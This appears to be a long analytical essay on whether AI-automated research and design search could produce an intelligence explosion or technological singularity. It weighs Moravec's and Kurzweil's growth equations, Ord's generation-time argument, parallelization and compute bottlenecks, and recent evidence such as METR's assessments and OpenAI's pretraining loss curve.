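### Whether a machine's understanding is enough

Whoever builds on a design needs to understand it, but that could be a machine. A machine that can predict which designs will work can skip the bad ones, reuse what it has learned and combine parts, even if it can't explain any of this to people. This makes the argument that progress must wait for human understanding much weaker.

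There is some evidence that machines can already do part of this. Claude helped to find the Riemann proof and then to shorten it, and it seems unlikely that it did either by trying steps at random. Anthropic describes an earlier attempt in which Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but extended previous mathematicians' ideas to produce a different new result. Claude also recommended that a human number theorist check the work. In the detector project, the program sometimes started a search from designs it had found for other frequencies, a crude way of building on earlier results without a human explaining them.

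Mistakes in a machine's understanding are harder to catch outside mathematics. If a machine's model of a liver is wrong, no proof checker like Lean can reject it, and people who can't follow the machine's reasoning may not notice until patients get sick. Asking the machine to explain itself is only a partial remedy. In September, OpenAI announced another Navier–Stokes result with both a written proof and a Lean proof. According to Torres's summary of their paper, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the written proof, which people could read, did not correspond to the Lean proof that the computer had checked.

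Testing can replace an explanation. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked, because they could see that patients fell asleep and woke up. If people insist on evidence from testing for every machine-made design, machine understanding will speed up invention more than it speeds up use.

### The Anti-Singularity

*The Anti-Singularity*, a 2026 online essay, takes the opposite view, that there may be nothing general for people or machines to understand. It starts from Jiayi Weng's proposal to have language models write and endlessly refine special-purpose programs instead of looking for general methods of learning. For instance, GPT-5.4 wrote a set of rules for playing the video game Doom. Such rules can work very well, but they don't help with chess.

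The essay is about what would follow if most of the world were like this. Its main example is biology, where billions of years of evolution have accumulated solutions with no overall plan, so researchers make progress piece by piece and their results rarely generalize. It also draws on Wolfram's idea that there is no shortcut to predicting what some systems will do. In such a world AI would still be extremely powerful, because it could try millions of possibilities while a person tried one, but there would be no single superintelligence. People would look after many different narrow systems and work out what had gone wrong with each.

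The best reply came from a reader who accepted the premise and asked why the gardeners would be human. If science requires a huge amount of trial and error, a superintelligence could organize it and build the narrow systems too. The essay's own example shows a general model building one for Doom. On this view, people still become obsolete, only more slowly. When someone else suggested an AI bureaucracy, the author answered that it would be as confused and inefficient as human ones.

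The reader is right that the model that wrote the rules for Doom could also write rules for chess, even though the Doom rules don't carry over. But the reader also agrees that an AI in such a world would not bootstrap itself to godlike powers, which concedes that progress would not be explosive. If nothing carries over between problems, as in the first column of the table, the number of problems solved grows only as fast as the computation used to solve them.

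It is unclear how much of the world is like this, and biology is a less convincing example than it used to be. Proteins evolved without a plan, yet models trained on their structures can now design new ones that work. The essay's argument is stronger for whole organisms, because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new drug will do to a patient.

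## Whether better designs lead to more computation and faster search

Some of the designs that a search finds could make computers faster or the search itself more efficient, which would speed up the next search. Without this feedback, cheap computation brings a burst of new technology but not explosive growth. Most designs don't contribute to the feedback. The ST5 antenna, for example, did not speed up the simulator used to evaluate it, and a better rocket engine wouldn't either. The feedback has to come from a fairly small group of inventions, mainly software, chips, and the machines and factories that make chips.

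### Moravec's equations

In 1999 Hans Moravec tried to put Vinge's singularity into a few lines of mathematics. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of its computers. He assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies the speed:

V = exp(W)

His reason was that independent inventions multiply each other's effects. If a better sorting method halves the computation a job needs and a better chip layout doubles the computation a chip can do, a computer with both finishes the job four times as fast.

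The outcome then depends on where new knowledge comes from. If people produce it at a steady rate, W = t and V = exp(t), which is an ordinary Moore's law. If computers produce all of it, at a rate proportional to their speed, then dW/dt = V. Because V = exp(W), this means that dV/dt = V × dW/dt = V². Starting from V = 1, the solution is

V = 1/(1 − t)

Speed doubles by t = 1/2, doubles again by t = 3/4, and is infinite at t = 1.

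Moravec thought it most realistic that people would keep working at a steady pace while computers gradually overtook them, so that knowledge grows at the rate dW/dt = 1 + V, where 1 is people's contribution and V is the computers'. If people alone would double computer speed every two years, and computers now contribute 1% as much knowledge as people do, the singularity arrives in about 13 years. Under an ordinary Moore's law, computers would by then only just be contributing as much as people.

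He admitted that V = exp(W) was "surely too optimistic", because a lot of new knowledge makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. But he found that a weaker assumption could still produce a singularity. If each piece of knowledge adds only a fixed amount of speed, so that V = W, growth is exponential. If the number of computers also grows in proportion to knowledge, total computing power is W², and the singularity returns.

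Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, replaced these cases with one equation:

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), which gives x = (n/(n − t))ⁿ

when x starts at 1. The singularity comes at t = n. An exponent of 2 puts it at t = 1 and an exponent of 1.01 at t = 100, so in this model any exponent above 1 eventually produces one.

### Kurzweil's objection

Kurzweil, Moravec and Vinge discussed this mathematics in a 2003 exchange, *Singularity math trialogue*. Kurzweil objected that linear gains in knowledge (W) often need exponential gains in computing power (V). If so, the rate at which knowledge grows is proportional to log V, not V. Since V = exp(W), log V = W, so dW/dt = W. Starting from W = 1, knowledge grows as exp(t) and computing power as exp(exp(t)), a double exponential with no singularity. Kurzweil preferred this result. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence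 Explosions*, he found it hard to see how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

| Rate at which knowledge grows | V if V = exp(W) | V if V = W |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Exponential | Linear |
| Proportional to V | Finite-time singularity | Exponential |
| Proportional to log V | Double exponential | Slightly faster than linear |

The records of chess programs and weather forecasts support Kurzweil's logarithm, and so does the arithmetic of picking the best of many random designs. But Kurzweil kept Moravec's optimistic assumption that each piece of knowledge multiplies computing power. Rejecting that assumption too leads to the bottom right corner of the table, where growth is slower than exponential.

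The two columns can be merged. If W counts only knowledge that speeds up computers, measured by the logarithm of the speedup, then V = exp(W) by definition and dW/dt is the growth rate of computing power. Moravec's case with V = W and dW/dt = V moves to the first column, with useful knowledge growing at a constant rate. The dispute is then about how fast useful knowledge grows as V rises. If that rate keeps rising without limit, even as slowly as log V, the growth of computing power is explosive. If the rate levels off because something other than computing power limits it, growth is exponential. If useful discoveries get harder faster than computers get better at making them, growth slows.

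Finney had worked out similar equations before he saw Moravec's. In a 1999 mailing-list discussion, *Re: Hans Moravec*, he doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power, because returns would diminish and coordinating ever more computers and people would get harder. Someone complained in reply that such exercises tried to reinvent fifty years of research on economic growth. The complaint was fair, because the equations show what follows from each assumption but give no reason to favor one over another.

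### The time each trip takes

Moravec's equations treat feedback as continuous, as if every slight improvement in computers immediately helped to design the next. In practice, someone has to finish a better chip or program before anyone can use it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, calls the length of one feedback cycle the *generation time*.

Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive trips, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ be the amounts they add to some measure of capability. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

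- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite total, and
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

If the times have no finite total, only finitely many trips finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the improvements have a finite total, capability never exceeds a fixed limit. If the times have a finite total and the improvements do not, infinitely many trips finish by a definite date, and capability passes every level by then.

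Under the theorem, how quickly the trips shorten matters much more than the size of each improvement. If the first trip takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many trips fit into two years. If the second trip takes half a year, the third a third of a year and the fourth a quarter, a million trips take 14 years, a trillion take 28, and the total time grows without limit. This second schedule rules out a singularity, however large the improvements, although growth could still be explosive. If the trips shorten only slightly faster, with the nth taking 1/n^1.01 years, even improvements that dwindle as 1/n are enough for a singularity about a century after the start.

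Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops, such as rewriting the software that surrounds a language model, take seconds. Training a better base model takes months, and developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the method that prints the finest features on today's chips, could take decades. Repeating only the fastest loop probably would not get far, because rewriting the software around an unchanged model soon stops producing improvements.

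Ord's most plausible scenario is therefore a limited explosion. Automation shortens the generation time, and the growth rate climbs until generations can't get any shorter. If each generation still improves capability by the same percentage, growth continues at a faster but constant rate and eventually flattens into an S-curve. Physical products would reach the constant phase early, because the time needed to build and test them limits how short a generation can be.

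### Dividing up the work

Besides shortening trips, a process can go faster by doing more at once. A bakery that doubles its staff, ovens and flour can bake twice as much bread because the second team can repeat what the first one does. A second research team has to do different work from the first to discover anything new.

Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that growth models have ignored these constraints. The models allow for diminishing returns, but they assume that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory. Adding any number of today's engineers would not make the factory twice as productive ten minutes later, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, usually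 over several rounds.

In Trammell's model, a project's effective research input is the smaller of two quantities. One is the raw amount of research effort. The other is the amount that people or machines can usefully divide, coordinate and put back together, which depends on what he calls *parallelization technology*. If a company has a million AI researchers but can find separate useful work for only ten thousand, a second million will not help. Once machines have automated research, there are three cases:

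- If parallelization technology improves at least as quickly as research effort grows, progress explodes just as the usual models predict.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but still faster than technology as a whole, there is a slower explosion.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but doesn't keep raising it.

Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but says hardly anyone has studied how fast parallelization technology improves. He expects a large one-time jump when AI systems replace people, since copies of a system can share code and results without years of training.

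An accurate simulator of the robot factory would be a parallelization technology, because engineers could use it to test many changes at once. This strengthens the case for design search, but the searches that are easiest to divide among computers tend to be the least efficient. A million computers can score a million random antenna designs simultaneously because no design depends on another. An evolutionary search has to wait for each generation's scores before it can breed the next, and an engineer who learns from every result waits even more often.

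### Faster chips

Moore's law is the best long record of a technology that helps design its own successor. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimates that the chip research behind it became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014.

This 18-fold increase in the research effort needed per doubling shows that chips did not get better by themselves. Skeptics cite it as evidence against an explosion, but it is small compared with the improvement in the chips. The number of transistors doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, so each doubling needed only about 14% more effort than the one before. If computers did all the research, and their research effort grew in proportion to their power, each doubling would supply 100% more effort, and the next would take only 57% as long. If the first doubling took two years and this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings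 would fit into less than five years.

Kurzweil's logarithm reverses the result. Suppose a search program can already test about a trillion (2⁴⁰) chip designs, and its useful output is proportional to the logarithm of the number it tests. Doubling its computing power raises its output by one part in 40, or 2.5%, but the next doubling requires 14% more output. Each doubling would therefore take about 12% longer than the last, and progress would slow. The same history of chips is compatible with an explosion if machines think like researchers and with a slowdown if they only test more candidates.

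Neither calculation includes the time needed to build a factory. TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Chipmakers have kept to a two-year cycle by starting on new plants and processes before the old ones are finished. The steps of a feedback loop can't overlap like this if designing each generation of computers requires the previous generation. If each cycle of the loop took three years and made computers ten times faster, their speed would increase by about 115% a year, which would be extraordinary but still steady growth.

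Search can improve the use of existing plants more quickly by finding better circuits for them to print, but making a batch of advanced chips still takes months. A new manufacturing process presents the same difficulties as a new alloy or crystal, because engineers have to make the materials and see how they behave.

### Faster software

A loop has the best chance of running quickly in software, because a program can test another program without building anything. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centers, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also sped up one of the calculations used to train the Gemini language models by 23%, cutting total training time by 1%. Since AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini, this is a case of search improving the tools it depends on.

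The savings are worth a lot of money to Google, but they add little to the next search. With 0.7% more computing power, a search can test 0.7% more candidates, and it would take about 330 successive savings of that size to test ten times as many. If each tenfold increase adds the same amount to the best design, all 330 savings together would add that amount only once. For the loop to explode, later searches would have to find much larger savings, or the search would have to improve in some way other than using less computation per candidate.

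Larger estimates come from models of AI research as a whole. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, studies the possibility of a software explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software while the amount of hardware stays about the same. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that the answer in many models depends on a number called r:

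r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Here r is the number of times efficiency doubles when research inputs double. Once AI systems do all the research, each doubling of efficiency lets a company run twice as many of them on the same computers. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the extra systems supply more research effort than the next doubling needs, and gradually dies out if r is below 1.

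In 2025, Davidson and his colleague Tom Houlden estimated that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle estimate of 1.2. The table shows what that range implies if the first doubling takes six months and twice as many AI researchers do twice as much work.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to become 1,000 times more efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | 9,000 years |
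| 0.8 | 19% longer | 12 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3 years |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | 15 months |

A range from 15 months to 9,000 years is too wide to be a useful forecast. Davidson and Houlden estimated a roughly 60% chance that fully automated software research would fit more than three years of progress into one year, and a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten years. Those are reasonable guesses, but small errors in measuring r could change them a lot.

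Davidson points out that some improvements to AI software work much better on large models than on small ones, so part of what looks like better software may be the effect of more hardware. In an example with invented numbers, a company's new methods are about 3.3 times as efficient as last year's when tested on this year's larger model, but only 2.5 times as efficient on a model of last year's size. Correcting for this would lower an r of 1.2 to about 0.9, which would change the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown. Davidson guesses that the actual correction is small, because companies probably measure progress every few months, and asks them to publish the data.

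For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models using each year's publicly known methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model recipes made it only 3.7 times as efficient. The split might be different for the largest models, but if most of the gains come from better data, a search through model designs alone leaves out the larger source of improvement.

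### The compute bottleneck

Software experiments need computers, though not factories. If a company had a thousand times as many AI researchers and no more hardware, each would get a thousandth as much computing time for experiments. The *compute bottleneck* objection is that this shortage could stop a software explosion even if r looked high in the past, when hardware and researchers grew together.

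In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, uses it to examine a loop in which more capable models do more research labor, which raises the total research effort, which in turn produces more capable models. Davidson estimates that AI labor has already roughly doubled the pace of progress, even though the growth of computing power had not accelerated. That rules out the strictest version of the objection, in which labor can't help at all unless computing power speeds up too, but bottlenecks could still appear later. Davidson concludes that an explosion has become more likely but "could go either way".

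This evidence is hard for anyone else to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread begun in 2024, suggests that a single good idea may explain the recent speedups at OpenAI and Anthropic. On an index of AI capabilities, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Nobody credited that change to AI doing research, because the models weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, and the blogger suspects that the company had simply adopted the same kind of training later. If so, each company has had one large jump, and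 Davidson's case for an explosion would lose much of its support, although Davidson notes that easier progress than expected is some evidence for a higher r.

AI systems might also get around the bottleneck by choosing better experiments, a skill researchers call *taste*. It plays the same role in AI research as guidance does in a design search. *TasteVal* (2026) compares the taste of AI systems with that of human experts and finds that the AI systems' taste is improving quickly. In a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, better taste alone can make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. This happened in 51% of simulations with the model's previous settings and in 88% with the new estimate of how fast taste improves. The higher figure assumes that taste keeps improving at the recent rate throughout the forecast.

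*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reaches a less optimistic result. In its model, more capable software raises the limit on what AI researchers could achieve, but only more efficient software increases their number. A fixed number of AI researchers can't sustain even exponential growth, because ideas keep getting harder to find. The two papers differ on how far better judgment can replace more workers. The same question applies to a guided search with a fixed supply of computers, and resolving it will probably take several more years of measurements.

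### OpenAI's loss curve

Language models begin with *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict the next piece of text. Their average prediction error is called the loss, or log-perplexity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's figures for models going back to GPT-3.5, hoping that AI companies would use them to agree on safety limits.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed for METR how well 13 models predicted the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. With loss measured in natural logarithms, this means perplexity went from shrinking by about 2% a year to shrinking by about 14%.

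This looks like the start of an explosion, and it happened while AI systems were taking on more of the research. But *gw's Shortform* (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled for two years to make its pretraining runs larger. Once it solved the problem, two years of human research took effect all at once, and the company could quickly use the computing power it had accumulated. The shape of the curve fits this well. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, so part of the later speed may be catching up. Ord has also suggested that the curve's shape may come from how OpenAI took the measurements.

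Other measures show a less dramatic change. Two broad indexes of AI capability show no matching change in early 2026, and Anthropic's loss also fell faster that year but with a less obvious break, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's estimate of the acceleration at OpenAI ranges from four to ten times, depending on how its researchers fit the lines. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Models could therefore have improved rapidly during the years when OpenAI's loss hardly moved.

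METR's fit consists of two straight lines. Even if AI caused the whole change between them, the fit shows one jump to a faster pace, whereas an explosion needs the pace to keep rising. In Ord's mathematics, whether growth ends in a singularity depends on the whole future course of the loop, so a singularity is difficult to establish from any short record. A few years of accelerating progress would be evidence for a singularity but could also be the early part of an S-curve.

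### What a software explosion would do for physical designs

Suppose the optimists are right about software, and within a year or two the same computers can run a thousand times as many simulations. Going from a million random rocket engine designs to a billion would make the best one 13% better if quality follows a bell curve, 39% better if it follows an exponential distribution, and about three times as good if it follows a power law. In the first two cases, engines would improve about as much as they would in a good decade of ordinary progress.

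Continued acceleration might not change this. In Kurzweil's version of the loop, the number of candidate designs would grow as a double exponential, like the number of recipes in Jones's model. Designs would improve explosively only if outstanding ones were common enough, as in a power-law distribution, or if computing power grew even faster.

Writing about AI, Ord similarly argues that unlimited computing power would solve many problems but might not produce good work in fields where no program can reliably judge the results. A software explosion would therefore help antenna designers almost immediately, but drug designers much less.

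A software explosion would probably help physical design more by improving how the search is guided than by supplying more candidates. But guiding searches in materials and medicine would still require data from physical measurements, and building each prototype would add time to the search.
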